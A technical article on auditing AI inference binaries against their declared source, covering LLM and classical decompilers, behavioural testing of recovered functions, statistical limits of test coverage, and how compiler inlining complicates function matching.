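| In the declared source | What remains in a stripped binary | What the decompiler prints |
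|---|---|---|
| Function name `scale` | an address | `FUN_00401136` |
| Variable names | nothing | `param_1`, `local_c` |
| Comments | nothing | nothing from the original |
| Types | sizes, and the instructions that use each value | an inferred type, often with conversions |
| Macros (named shorthand for code or constants) | the expanded code or number | the same, without the name |
| Branches switched off at compile time | nothing | nothing |

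Many different source files therefore compile to the same binary. Renaming a variable or rewriting a comment changes the source but not the instructions. This can matter to an audit, as in this fragment:

```c
#ifdef BRAND_BOOST
    if (n > BRAND_TOKEN) scores[BRAND_TOKEN] += 0.5f;
#endif
```

The compiler includes the middle line only if the build defines `BRAND_BOOST`. If `BRAND_TOKEN` is 31000, a build with the option on produces the same instructions as the altered source in the running example, and a build with it off produces the same instructions as the clean source. Liu and colleagues note that the preprocessor resolves macros and conditions before compilation, so the binary is identical to one built from already expanded code. An auditor who finds the extra addition in recovered code has to search the declared source for a disabled branch that would explain it.

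Recovered code can thus be equivalent to the declared source, but nobody can show from the binary that it is the original text. This is true even of matching decompilation, the strictest form, which aims to produce C that compiles to byte-identical machine code. Whoever writes that C still has to invent the names and comments. According to gambiconf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?*, the practice is popular among people who recreate the source of old video games.

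Losing the original source text does little harm to an audit, which checks behaviour. If the recovered code compiles back to the shipped function's exact bytes, the auditor has good evidence that the decompiler translated that function correctly.

### Two families of LLM decompiler

An LLM decompiler uses a language model to write likely source code for a given input. Abusabha and Hwang trace the idea to 2018, when Katz and colleagues used a neural network to translate snippets of assembly into C. By 2023, *SLaDe* (Armengol-Estapé, Woodruff and colleagues) was translating whole functions with a 200-million-parameter model. Training such models takes many pairs of compiled and source functions. *Decompile-Bench* (Tan, Tian and colleagues) started with about 100 million pairs from public repositories and kept two million after removing duplicates and trivial code.

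Some LLM decompilers rewrite the output of a classical decompiler. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 methods, 12 of which could work this way. SK2Decompile, for example, uses one model to recover the code's structure and another to choose names. Agent4Decompile uses models for three repair jobs (syntax, compilation and execution) and a script to check their results. Other LLM decompilers work directly from assembly or a similar low-level form. Nine of the 18 methods could do this, including three that accept either kind of input.

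Models that rewrite a decompiler's output currently have the advantage over models that work directly from assembly. In Kohli and colleagues' trials, the rewriting models did better on average on all seven measures, including readability and correct behaviour. The researchers' explanation is that Ghidra's output looks much the same whichever processor the binary was built for, whereas a model trained on one processor's assembly struggles with another's.

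Rewriting would certainly help with the running example. A good model might turn Ghidra's version of `apply_temperature` into this:

```c
void apply_temperature(float *logits, int n_vocab, float temp) {
    for (int i = 0; i < n_vocab; i++)
        logits[i] = scale_logit(logits[i], temp);
    if (n_vocab > 31000)
        logits[31000] += 0.5f;
}
```

Here the extra line is obvious. But the names are predictions, and nothing in the stripped binary confirms them. Kohli and colleagues warn that these models can also produce code that looks flawless but subtly changes what the program does.

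The type of input affects which mistakes are likely. A model that receives only the function's assembly gets the address of the constant 0.5 but not its value, so it has to guess how much the program adds. RlDecompiler, one of the methods in the review, supplies the missing values by extracting strings and floating-point constants from the binary and adding them to the model's input. A model that rewrites a classical decompiler's output usually gets the constant but carries over any wrong types.

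A language model used to rewrite decompiler output may have seen open-source code such as llama.cpp in training. If it recognises a function, it might reproduce the published version from memory and leave out a line that exists only in the shipped binary. The rewritten function would then match the published source even though the binary doesn't. Classical decompilers can't make this mistake, so an auditor should compare their output with the rewritten version and check that every branch, constant and memory write in one has a counterpart in the other.

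### Clean code that is wrong

Classical decompiler output can also mislead a reader. Liu and colleagues' benchmark, DeBench, contains a function named `nested_if_deep`. It takes five signed integers, *a* to *e*, checks in order whether each is above zero, and returns the position of the first that is not, counting from 0. If all five are above zero, it returns 5.

The angr version is a chain of `if` and `else if` statements, which Liu and colleagues consider easier to follow than the original. However, it declares all five parameters as `unsigned int`, a type that has no negative values. The bits that represent −5 in a signed integer represent 4,294,967,291 in an unsigned one, which is above zero. When *a* is −5 and the other parameters are 1, the source returns 0, but angr's version returns 5 because all five tests succeed.

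Ghidra's version is ugly. It adds a variable, hides an assignment inside a condition, and writes the last test as `return (0 < e) + 4`. In C, a comparison gives 1 if true and 0 if false, so this line returns 5 when *e* is positive and 4 otherwise, as the source does. Ghidra also keeps the signed types.

Liu and colleagues recompiled both versions and ran them on inputs that included negative numbers. Ghidra's version matched the original every time, but angr's did not. Although angr's version is the more readable in this example, angr had the lowest average readability scores of the five decompilers in the study. Type errors like angr's, which change a program's behaviour, were the most common cause among the 60 failures that Liu and colleagues examined by hand.

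An auditor who compared these versions with the source by eye would probably prefer angr's, because it looks more like what a programmer would write. The only visible sign of trouble is one word in the parameter list. An auditor who notices it still has to find out whether the binary or the decompiler is at fault. They can do this by checking the machine code, because Intel and AMD processors have separate conditional jumps for signed and unsigned integers (`jle` and `jbe` in this kind of test). Ghidra links most parts of its output to the address of the instruction behind them.

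The auditor can avoid many such false alarms by decompiling a rebuilt copy of the declared source with the same tool and comparing the two outputs, since most of the tool's quirks will appear in both. This can also hide a real change. If a developer had replaced signed integers with unsigned ones in the shipped version, a decompiler that printed `unsigned int` for both copies would make them look identical. For functions that matter, the auditor should also compare the instructions or run both versions on inputs chosen to expose a difference, such as negative numbers.

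## Testing recovered functions by running them

Someone judging recovered code by eye can pick the wrong version, as would happen with `nested_if_deep`. The alternative is to compile the recovered function, run it and check its results, which is how researchers score decompilers. An auditor can use the same tools but has to be more careful about which program's results to treat as correct.

### Recompilability and re-executability

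Researchers usually report two rates. Recompilability is the share of functions whose recovered code compiles again:

```
recompilability = functions whose recovered code compiles / all functions
```

A high rate suggests that the code obeys the language's rules on syntax and types, as *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) notes. It does not show that the code does the right thing. Re-executability is meant to measure that. Tan and colleagues begin with an ideal definition, in which a recovered function *d* is re-executable if it agrees with the source function *s* on the set *X* of all inputs:

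```
s(x) = d(x)   for every x in X
```

This is semantic equivalence, and running the functions can establish it only if somebody tries every input. In practice, Tan and colleagues replace *X* with a finite set of tests, *T*:

```
s(x) = d(x)   for every x in T

re-executability = functions that compile and agree on T / all functions
```

Published pass rates come from running functions on a finite set of inputs, and they have risen quickly. In 2025, the best model that Tan and colleagues tested passed on 39.6% of a set of small functions compiled at O2. *ExeBench-FHD* (Ashok, Divakaran and Balachandran, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol the assembly of functions from ExeBench, a large collection of C functions with tests, also compiled at O2. The model's output passed for 80.5% of them on 64-bit Intel and AMD processors. The two sets differ in difficulty, so the numbers are only a rough guide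 to progress. In the part of ExeBench used, 27% of functions have trivial bodies, mostly one or two lines long, which raises the pass rate.

### Source, binary and recovered code

An audit involves three programs. Call the declared source *S*, the shipped binary *B* and the recovered code *R*.

In a published benchmark, the researchers compile *S* themselves, so *B* behaves like *S* unless the compiler has a bug. If *R* then gives a different result from *S*, the decompiler made a mistake or the test was unfair. In an audit, nobody knows whether *B* behaves like *S*, so a difference between *R* and *S* could come from a decompiler mistake or from the developer shipping code that behaves differently from *S*.

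| *B* behaves like *S* | *R* behaves like *B* | Testing *R* against *S* |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | a correct pass |
| yes | no | a false alarm |
| no | yes | a correct failure |
| no | no | usually a failure, but a false match if the decompiler's error hides the change |

The auditor therefore has to compare *R* with both *B* and *S*. If *R* agrees with both on some input, then *B* and *S* agree on that input too. If *R* agrees with *B* but not with *S*, the auditor has found a real divergence between *B* and *S*.

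Some false alarms come from the test harness, the code that calls a function and checks its results. For example, Ghidra moved the temperature to the front of `apply_temperature`'s parameters, so a harness written for the declared source won't compile with Ghidra's version, although the translation is correct. Ashok and colleagues measured the effect on functions that mix floating-point parameters with integers or pointers. GPT 6 Sol's output passed for 52.8% of these functions when the model was given the function alone, and for 69.8% when it was also given an example call and the program's stored data.

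A recovered function can also fail its tests because a constant is missing from the code the model sees. One ExeBench function uses the constant 1.5, but GPT 6 Sol had only the code and guessed 1.0. Optimised code may also contain no trace of a function's unused parameters. For functions with an unused parameter, 29.4% of GPT 6 Sol's answers passed the original harness, but 63.4% passed a harness that accepted calls with or without that parameter.

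Auditors can avoid many of these false alarms because they have the whole binary, including the data and usually the callers. They should give the decompiler all of it, not just a single function.

A false match requires a decompilation error that happens to undo the change. Such an error is unlikely with a classical decompiler, whose output can differ in meaning from the binary but usually in well-understood ways, according to *Faultless* (2026). It is more likely with a language model, because models tend to write ordinary code and the declared source will often look more ordinary than a tampered version. The model may also have memorised the declared source.

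Automatic repair can also produce a false match. Researchers often let a language model edit recovered code until it passes its tests. If an auditor did this with the altered `apply_temperature` and took the expected results from *S*, the tests would show that the score for token 31,000 was 0.5 too high. The model would then delete the extra line, which is the evidence the auditor was looking for, and the code would pass every test. Expected results for repair must therefore come from *B*.

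### Running the shipped function directly

Often the auditor doesn't need *R* at all. If the function in *B* can run by itself, the auditor can compile *S* and test the two directly, and then no decompiler error can get in the way. For `apply_temperature` in the O0 build, the procedure would be:

1. Load *B* into memory on an isolated machine and find the function at address 401165.
2. Put the address of a list of scores in the register `rdi`, the length *n* in `esi` and the temperature in `xmm0`, then call the function.
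3. Give the compiled version of *S* its own copy of the same list, with the same *n* and *t*.
4. Compare all *n* scores, allowing for rounding, and any other memory that the function could have changed.

The last step matters because `apply_temperature` returns nothing and only changes the list. Abusabha and Hwang warn that checks based on return values can overlook side effects. *Decaf* (2026) therefore tests both a function's output and its effects on the program's state.

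*Revisiting Re-executability* (Hu, Wang and Leach, 2026) presents SymDec, which runs the original binary in this way. SymDec needs the function's address and the types of its arguments and result, but not its name. An auditor can take the types from *S*, as long as the callers in *B* pass arguments that fit them. SymDec runs Intel and AMD code directly and ARM code in an emulator.

Direct testing is harder for functions that depend on files, other threads or global variables, because the auditor has to recreate those conditions. It is impossible without suitable hardware or an emulator, or if the compiler has merged the function into its caller. In such cases *R* may be the only version that can run on its own. After a direct test has failed, the auditor can also use *R* to find out why the two results differ.

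SymDec is designed to repair recovered code. Hu and colleagues took 120 functions, compiled each for two kinds of processor at four optimisation levels, and had a language model repair Ghidra's output for all 960 versions. The final code passed its ten tests in 97.2% of cases.

They then took the first version of each function that passed all ten tests and looked for differences the tests had missed. Fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs, found confirmed differences in 2.4% of the functions. Symbolic comparison found differences in 4.5%. It describes each path through the two programs as a set of equations and uses a solver to look for an input on which the results differ. Both figures are minimums. Among the final versions, the symbolic search finished without finding a difference in 56.5% of all cases, and many of the rest ran out of time.

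Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function that checks whether a request fits inside a block of memory. The recovered version adds the request's starting position and length, then compares the sum with the block's size. The sum is a 32-bit number, so it returns to 0 when it reaches 4,294,967,296. A request that starts at 4,294,967,040 with a length of 256 gives a sum of 0, so the recovered code accepts it, although the original rejects it. With a block of 4,096 bytes and random 32-bit values for both numbers, only about one test in a million would reveal the error.

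### What ordinary tests miss

*When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) gives the broadest measurement of such errors. Its benchmark, Decompile-Diverge, generates inputs separately for each function instead of using fixed tests. It first writes a small driver that turns a file of bytes into arguments. A fuzzer called AFL++ then runs the original function and collects inputs that reach new parts of it. Finally, the benchmark runs the recovered function on the same inputs.

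The test compares the recovered function with the original on the return value, the bytes written through pointers and the program's writable global variables. It ignores the stack, the registers and the layout of memory, which recompilation can change harmlessly. A separate build with AddressSanitizer, a compiler feature that detects invalid memory accesses, catches crashes. A function counts as matched if it agrees with the original on every input tested. Because these inputs are only a sample, the match rate is an upper limit on true agreement, and the divergence rate is a lower limit on true divergence.

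The benchmark covers 3,089 functions. Of these, 2,511 come from four collections that researchers were already using to test decompilers, 291 from libraries on GitHub, and 287 from open-source projects with published vulnerabilities. Liu, Raff and Micinski tested eight LLM decompilers, with Ghidra and Hex-Rays for comparison. Four of the eight rewrite a classical decompiler's output, three work from assembly, and they tested the general-purpose model GLM-5.2 both ways.

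A recovered function can pass every test even when the tests miss part of its behavior, as happened with `decode6`, a function in ExeBench. It converts a position number into coordinates on a grid of vertical bands, each six columns wide except the last, which takes whatever width is left. ExeBench supplies ten tests for it, none of which reaches the last band. SK2Decompile and LLM4Decompile, two of the rewriting systems, each produced a version that passed all ten.

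On a grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high, a full band is six columns wide and holds 6 × 8 = 48 positions. The first two bands hold 96, so position 100 is in the third, which is only four columns wide. The original function subtracts 96, which leaves 4, or one full row into the band, and returns (12, 6). SK2Decompile's version uses a single variable for both the normal band width and the width of the current band. When it reaches the last band, it sets that variable to 4, so it subtracts 2 × 8 × 4 = 64 instead of 96 and returns (8, −2), which is outside the grid. Its output matched the original's on 70 of 100 generated inputs.

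Ghidra's and Hex-Rays's versions matched the original function on all 100 inputs. LLM4Decompile's matched on 66, and its mismatches have a different cause from SK2Decompile's. The original uses division to decide whether a position is in the last band, while LLM4Decompile's version uses multiplication. The two methods are algebraically equivalent, but on a grid ten billion columns wide and a billion rows high, the product is too large for a 64-bit integer and the comparison gives the wrong answer. An auditor could reasonably dismiss that input, since the grid has more positions than the function's position number can hold. SK2Decompile's error, however, occurs on a small grid. The number of mismatches doesn't distinguish between these cases, so someone has to decide which inputs are valid.

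Across the three collections that come with tests, 12,133 recovered functions passed every supplied test, but 4.9% of them diverged on the generated inputs. About three-quarters of those that diverged gave a different result without crashing. Conversely, 1.2% of all the functions scored by both methods failed a supplied test but matched on every generated input, so auditors should use both the supplied tests and the generated inputs.

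### More code that compiles, less that agrees

On the GitHub functions, the two usual goals of decompilation pulled apart. All figures in this table are percentages of the 291 functions.

| Tool | Input | Compiles | Matches | Diverges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | binary | 75 | 74 | 1 |
| Hex-Rays | binary | 81 | 78 | 3 |
| LLM4Decompile | Ghidra's output | 90 | 62 | 28 |
| DeGPT with a Qwen model | Ghidra's output | 74 | 69 | 5 |
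| GLM-5.2 | Hex-Rays' output | 80 | 71 | 9 |
| SK2Decompile | Hex-Rays' output | 41 | 32 | 9 |
| GLM-5.2 | assembly | 41 | 28 | 13 |
| Nova | assembly | 11 | 3 | 8 |

Rewriting Ghidra's output with LLM4Decompile raised the share of functions that compiled from 75% to 90%, but lowered the share that behaved like the original from 74% to 62%. Almost all of Ghidra's compiled functions behaved correctly, while about three in ten of LLM4Decompile's did not. The rewrite fixed 42 functions that had not matched the original and broke 77 that had.

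Ghidra's failures are easier for an auditor to deal with. If its code doesn't compile, the auditor knows something is missing and can fix it or turn to the machine code. But if a rewritten function compiles and behaves differently from the machine code, the auditor may mistake the decompiler's error for the developer's.

Recompilability also depends on the test conditions. Hu and colleagues used different functions and harnesses, and found that Ghidra's unrepaired output compiled for 10.8% of one set of functions and 18.8% of another, far below the 75% here. Ghidra writes placeholders such as `undefined4`, which stands for four bytes of unknown type, and C compilers reject these placeholders unless they are defined.

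Liu, Raff and Micinski trace much of the divergence to details the language model invents. Ghidra might describe a value only as the four bytes at position 40 in some structure. A language model tends to give the structure a type and the value a field name, and it can get the size or position wrong. The researchers looked for fields, types and called functions whose names appeared in neither the classical decompiler's output nor the source. Among GitHub functions that compiled, 53% of those with such a name diverged, compared with 20% of those without one. A function's difficulty may cause both the invented names and the divergence, but an auditor can still easily check for new names as a warning sign.

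Rewriting sometimes removed a function's vulnerability. Each of the 287 vulnerable functions had a known input that made it crash. LLM4Decompile produced code that compiled for 183 of them, and 25 of those no longer crashed on that input, which never happened with Ghidra's output.

Comparing the recovered code *R* with the declared source *S*, without also running the shipped binary *B*, could produce a false match. Suppose a developer fixes a memory bug in *S* but ships an old build that still contains it. If the language model leaves the bug out of *R*, then *R* will agree with *S* on an input that crashes *B*, and the auditor will conclude that the developer shipped the fix. Running *B* on the same input would reveal the bug.

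The study did not include the strongest commercial models, which may do better. Ashok and colleagues' results for GPT 6 Sol do not show whether they would, because those results are based on ExeBench's own tests, the kind that `decode6` passed.

### Rebuilding whole programs

Matching one function is much easier than matching a whole program. DeBench, the benchmark that contains `nested_if_deep`, measures the difference. Liu and colleagues grouped its 240 functions into eight source files. They compiled each file 80 ways, with two compilers and five optimisation settings, for four kinds of processor, with and without debug information, producing 640 binaries.

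In one study, researchers ran five classical decompilers on every binary and had language models repair the output, with up to 50 rounds of editing and recompiling. If the result compiled into a working file, they ran it and the original under Frida, a tool that records a program's function calls and output while it runs. They scored a rebuilt program as exact if it printed all the same results in the same order, and as partial if it printed only some of them.

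The best combination was IDA Pro, the commercial package that includes Hex-Rays, with Qwen3.5-Plus as the repair model. It rebuilt about 73% of the 640 binaries, but only 22.3% of the 640 gave an exact or partial match. Exact matches were very rare. With GLM-4.7 doing the repairs, the five decompilers together produced 1,945 rebuilt programs, and 24 of them, or 1.2%, matched exactly. (The paper's abstract gives 1.2% as the best combination's result, but its detailed counts show that the figure covers all five decompilers. IDA Pro alone managed 15 of 445, or 3.4%.)

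These results look far worse than Decompile-Diverge's, partly because each program contains about 30 functions. If every function had an independent 90% chance of being right, all 30 would be right in only about 4% of programs (0.9^30). Individual functions did better than whole programs. Where Liu and colleagues could compare individual calls, 78.5% had matching inputs and outputs. For angr, 91.3% of the compared calls matched, but only 28 of its 306 rebuilt programs matched even partly.

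An auditor should test one recovered function at a time and leave the rest of the program as it is, rather than try to rebuild a whole inference engine from recovered code.

The choice of decompiler mattered more than the choice of repair model. With Qwen3.5-Plus as the repair model, the share of exact or partial matches ranged from 1.1% for the open-source decompiler RetDec to 22.3% for IDA Pro. With IDA Pro as the decompiler, the share ranged only from 13.9% to 22.3% across repair models. Programs compiled at O3 did better than those compiled at O0, even though their recovered code was harder to read.

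The C++ result is the most worrying for audits of AI software, since llama.cpp is mostly C++. DeBench has one file of object-oriented C++, with 12 functions that use features such as inheritance and templates. Every program rebuilt from it failed, and none produced any function calls to compare. Twelve functions are a small sample, and much of the arithmetic in an inference engine is closer to plain C. But code that relies on these features probably needs direct testing in *B*.

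### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an auditor tests *B* against *S* on *n* random inputs and finds no difference. Let *p* be the probability that a random input exposes a difference. If the inputs are independent, all *n* tests pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
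p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)
p ≈ 3/n   when n is large, because -ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0
```

If a recovered function passes a thousand tests on randomly sampled inputs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of inputs it gets wrong is about 0.3%. With a million passed tests the limit is about 0.0003%, and with ten it is about 26%. Even if ExeBench's ten tests for a function were a random sample, passing all of them would be consistent with a wrong answer on a quarter of inputs.

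A low rate of altered calls can still matter in heavy use. A service that generates a billion tokens a day applies the temperature about a billion times. After a million clean tests, the limit of three in a million would allow 3,000 altered calls a day.

The limit also applies to one function at a time. An auditor who tests 1,000 functions and wants 95% confidence in all the limits together needs a higher limit for each, ln(1,000/0.05)/*n*, or about 9.9/*n*. The formula doesn't apply to fuzzing, because each input depends on earlier results. Fuzzing may well find more errors than random testing, but finding none gives no comparable limit on *p*.

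The most important restriction is that *p* depends on how the auditor draws the inputs. Lists of 100 scores never reach the extra line in the altered `apply_temperature`, so for them *p* is exactly 0. A million tests that found no difference would correctly put *p* below 0.0003% for lists of that length, but a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would still run the extra line on every call.

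Random lengths help only if the range is wide enough. If the auditor picks each length at random between 1 and 32,000, about 3.1% of the lists are long enough to trigger the change, and a hundred tests have about a 4% chance of missing it. If the lengths stop at 31,000, no test will trigger it, however many the auditor runs.

Fuzzing could fail here for the same reason. Decompile-Diverge generates its inputs from the original function, which in an audit would be the one in *S*. That function has no branch at 31,000, so short lists already run every line of it and nothing guides the fuzzer toward longer ones. The driver may also cap the size of the list. A list of 31,001 scores takes 124,004 bytes, far more than a typical test buffer holds.

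The auditor should therefore record which instructions run in *B* as well as which lines run in *S*. Tests on lists of 100 scores would cover the whole declared function but never reach the instruction in *B* that adds 0.5. The comparison just before that instruction contains the number 31,000, so the auditor can see what length to try next.

Tests with full coverage can still miss errors. The faulty memory check in Hu and colleagues' example runs the same addition and comparison on every input, so whether its answer is wrong depends only on the values. Testing every combination of values is rarely possible. `scale` takes two 32-bit numbers, which gives 2^64 combinations, and running them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years.

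## How function inlining breaks function-by-function comparison

Testing one function at a time assumes that each function in the declared source has a counterpart in the shipped binary. This is nearly always true in unoptimised (O0) builds, but often false in the optimised builds that people download, because the compiler has copied some functions into others and deleted the originals.

### How compilers choose what to inline

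Inlining removes the overhead of a call, but its main benefit is that the compiler can then optimise the calling and called functions together. It usually makes the file larger, since one function may be copied into many places. The two main open-source compilers handle this trade-off differently.

*A Deep Dive into Function Inlining and its Security Implications* (Abusabha, Uhm and colleagues, 2025) describes how LLVM, the framework behind Clang, decides separately for each call whether to inline it. LLVM estimates a cost from the instructions in the called function and inlines the call if the cost is below a threshold, which starts at 225 at O2 and 250 at O3. The cost normally starts at zero, but it starts at −15,000 if the called function is static (visible only within its own source file) and no other calls to it remain, so LLVM inlines almost any such function.

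According to *1-to-1 or 1-to-n?* (Jia, Fan and colleagues, 2021), GCC ranks calls by the estimated benefit of inlining them, then inlines them in that order until the added code reaches a limit. At O1 and above, it also inlines static functions that have only one caller. In Binutils, a set of tools for handling binaries, GCC followed this rule and inlined a function of 19,083 lines into a caller of fewer than ten.

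Programmers can override both compilers. The attribute `always_inline` takes effect even at O0, and `noinline` keeps a function separate.

### The example at O2

`scale` is so short that either compiler would probably inline it at O2. Decompiled in Ghidra's style, the altered `apply_temperature` might then look like this:

```c
void FUN_00401190(float param_1, float *param_2, int param_3)
{
  float *pfVar1;
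  float fVar2;

  if (0 < param_3) {
    pfVar1 = param_2;
    do {
      fVar2 = *pfVar1;
      if (0.0 < param_1) {
        fVar2 = fVar2 / param_1;
      }
      *pfVar1 = fVar2;
      pfVar1 = pfVar1 + 1;
    } while (pfVar1 != param_2 + param_3);
    if (0x7918 < param_3) {
      param_2[0x7918] = param_2[0x7918] + 0.5;
    }
  }
  return;
}
```

The call to `scale` is gone, and the function's test and division are now inside the loop. Nothing marks where the code from `scale` begins or ends.

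A separate copy of `scale` may still be in the file. The declared source doesn't make `scale` static, so the compiler keeps a copy in case code in another file calls it. When Abusabha and colleagues compiled coreutils, a collection of basic Unix commands, at O3, the compiler inlined 1,183 of 2,070 functions but removed only 997 of those it inlined. An auditor who tests a leftover copy may be testing code that the program never runs. The copy normally behaves the same as the inlined code, because both come from the same source, but somebody who edited the machine code after compilation could have changed only the inlined version in the loop.

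### Several source functions in one

Suppose that `apply_temperature` is static and its only call is in a larger function, `sample_token`. LLVM inlines from the bottom of the call graph up, so it copies `scale` into `apply_temperature`, then copies the result into `sample_token`. This is called nested inlining. An auditor who looks for `apply_temperature` in the binary won't find it. One who compares the binary's `sample_token` with its source will find a loop, a division and an addition of 0.5 that the source of that function doesn't contain. All three look like undeclared code, although only the addition is.

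Jia and colleagues give a real case from the Linux kernel, where a function called `scm_send` had a known vulnerability. In their compiled kernel, `scm_send` exists only as code inlined into its caller, `netlink_sendmsg`, along with three other functions. One of these, `scm_set_cred`, came in as part of `scm_send`. Existing matching tools compared `scm_send` with the whole of `netlink_sendmsg`, gave the pair a low similarity score and so missed the vulnerability. The researchers found the code only by reading the debug information.

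### Other changes to function boundaries

The compiler handles each source file separately, so it can't normally inline a function whose body is in another file. Link-time optimisation removes this limit by postponing part of the compilation until the linker has the whole program. It also lets the linker treat most functions as private to the program, so fewer separate copies of inlined functions remain.

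Other transformations change the number of functions without inlining whole ones.

| Change | What the compiler or linker does | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | makes a special version of a function, such as a `scale` for callers that always pass a temperature of 1 | several binary functions from one source function |
| Outlining | moves a block of instructions, often a repeated one, into a new function | a binary function that nobody wrote |
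| Merging | keeps one copy of functions with identical machine code | one binary function for several unrelated source functions |
| C++ templates | generates a version of the function for each data type that the program uses | several similar functions from one piece of source |

Merging identical functions can be particularly confusing. If two functions both just return 0, the linker may keep one and send all calls to it. The recovered code then appears to call the wrong function, although the program behaves correctly. GCC labels many of the specialized copies it makes of functions with suffixes such as `.constprop`, but stripping the binary removes the labels.

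### How common inlining is

Jia and colleagues' 2021 study is the main measurement. It covers 88 projects, which the researchers compiled in many configurations to get about 32 million binary functions. They labelled the inlining automatically, using builds with debug information:

1. The debug information links each instruction address to a line of source.
2. A source-code analyser finds the source function that contains the line.
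3. The disassembler IDA Pro finds the binary function that contains the address.
4. If the instructions of one binary function lead to more than one source function, inlining has affected it.

By this method, inlining affected 2.7% of binary functions in 51 GNU packages at O0, 26.4% at O2 and 39.3% at O3. At O3, it affected 46.5% in a group of 12 projects that includes the cryptography library OpenSSL, and more than 70% in coreutils compiled with Clang and link-time optimisation. The study's summary range of 40% to 70% therefore describes heavily optimised builds, and reaching the top of that range requires link-time optimisation. An affected function contained two to four inlined functions on average, and some in OpenSSL contained more than 2,000.

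*N2NMatcher* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of link-time optimisation, also found that inlining is common. Across 3,024 binaries from 28 projects, inlining affected more than 62% of functions with Clang at O2 and O3, and 64.7% with GCC at O3. With Clang, the average number of functions in a binary fell from 614 at O0 to about 356.

Nobody appears to have published such a measurement for an AI inference engine. Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome browser, is probably the closest guide because it is also a large C++ program compiled for speed. In its release build, the 2021 study found inlining in 57.9% of functions, with an average of 3.5 inlined functions in each. If llama.cpp is similar, most functions in its release files contain code from more than one source function.

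### How much it harms matching

To put numbers on the problem, the 2026 study gives each binary function *b* a set *M*(*b*), the source functions that contributed code to it. Two binary functions match exactly if their sets are equal, and partly if the sets overlap. In the running example:

```
O0:  M(scale) = {scale}    M(apply_temperature) = {apply_temperature}
O2:  M(scale) = {scale}    M(apply_temperature) = {apply_temperature, scale}
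```

The two versions of `apply_temperature` match only partly, although they do the same thing. When binaries came from different compilers at the same optimization level, 56.8% of functions matched exactly. This fell to 39.9% for the same compiler at different levels, and to 30.2% when both differed. Most of the rest matched partly. Even an exact match does not prove that the shipped code is the same as the published source. *M* records only which source functions contributed, so an extra line inside `apply_temperature` would not change it.

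Tools that match each binary function to one source function do much worse when the binary function contains code inlined from others. The 2021 study tested CodeCMR, which uses neural networks to search source code for the origin of a binary function. Between optimization levels O0 and O3, the share of searches that ranked the right source function first fell only slightly for functions without inlining, but by about 30 percentage points for functions with it. CodeCMR succeeded in nearly 80% of searches when the inlined code was shorter than the function's own code, and in almost none when it was longer.

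The study also reports a 40% loss in vulnerability detection, which seems to refer to similarity scores, not the share of vulnerabilities missed. At O3, the tool Vulseeker gave an average score of 94% to vulnerable functions not involved in inlining and 56% to those inlined into another function. The practical effect is clearer in a test of BinXray, which checks whether a binary contains a security patch. When its reference copies came from builds without inlining, BinXray correctly classified only about two-fifths of the vulnerable functions that had absorbed others, and couldn't analyse most of the rest.

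### Predicting what the compiler inlined

If the auditor knew which functions the compiler had combined, they could combine the same functions in the source before comparing. *BinPro* (Miyani, Huang and Lie, 2017) describes a tool that tries to predict this. The tool learns from other programs which functions compilers tend to inline, then adds combined versions of caller and callee to the list of source functions. It also keeps the originals in case the prediction is wrong. To match functions, it compares features that usually survive compilation, such as text strings, whole-number constants and calls to other functions.

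The predictor, trained on GCC and tested on Intel's compiler, identified 73% of inlined functions and wrongly flagged 17% of the others. That was accurate enough for BinPro to tell programs apart. Across 18 programs and libraries, it matched an average of 81% of a binary's functions to the right source code, and never fewer than 59%. When given source code for a different program with a similar purpose, it never matched more than 43%.

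BinPro's score is too coarse for an audit. Bind, the largest program in the test, has 4,764 functions, so a malicious change to one of them would move its score by about 0.02 percentage points. BinPro could show that a binary came from some version of llama.cpp, but not that it came from the declared version.

A compiler may inline a function in one place and not in another, so O2NMatcher predicts inlining for each call separately. In *Comparing One with Many*, Jia, Fan and colleagues (2022) trained it on details such as the size of both functions, whether the call is inside a loop and how many of its arguments are constants. O2NMatcher then groups source functions that would probably end up together and adds the groups to the search. For binary functions with inlining, this raised the share of correct first choices from 34.5% to 40.9%. The predictions are the weak point, since O2NMatcher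 recovered only 54% of the groupings that the compilers had made.

### Searching for a function inside another

Another approach allows for a function being surrounded by other code. *Cross-Inlining Binary Function Similarity Detection* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents CI-Detector, which compares the instructions and branches of two binary functions to estimate whether one is inside the other. In the reported results, 81% of the pairs it flagged were real matches (precision), and it found 97% of the real matches (recall).

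Those figures come from a test in which half of the pairs were real, so they imply that CI-Detector also flagged about 23% of the unrelated pairs. An auditor searching a binary of 2,000 functions for the one that absorbed `scale` would get around 450 false alarms. Small functions are the most likely to cause them, because many larger functions do something similar.

*Behavioral Containment* (Yang, Luo and Li, 2026) presents SBIND, a newer tool that works from source code. It breaks a function into paths from its entry to each exit and lists the operations on each path, such as tests, memory reads and calls, in order. It does the same with decompiled code, then looks for a binary function whose paths contain the source function's operations in the same order, even if other operations come between them. SBIND ranked the correct function first in 77.9% of 32,008 searches of stripped binaries,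 compared with 45.7% for SBridge, the best earlier tool.

SBridge's published results had looked better partly because of how its developers counted ties. In one search, 185 of 534 candidates tied for first place, and the developers counted this as a success because the right function was among them.

SBIND can cope with inlining because it tolerates extra operations, but this tolerance is also a weakness in an audit. The altered `apply_temperature` contains everything in the declared version, in the right order, and then adds 0.5 to one score. A search for the declared behaviour would report a good match. Such tools can help an auditor find where to look, but someone must then account for every remaining operation in the binary function, either by tracing it to another inlined function or by treating it as undeclared.

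### Comparing whole call trees

Inlining moves code between a function and the functions it calls, but their combined code stays much the same. The auditor can therefore compare `apply_temperature` together with everything it calls. This group contains two functions at O0 and one at O2, but the contents are equivalent.

It is hard to decide where to stop adding called functions, because a complete call tree can include much of the program. Bingo, an early tool, uses fixed rules to choose which ones to include. When the 2021 study compared O0 builds with O3 builds, these rules missed about 40% of the functions that the compiler had inlined, and roughly two-thirds of the functions they included were unnecessary.

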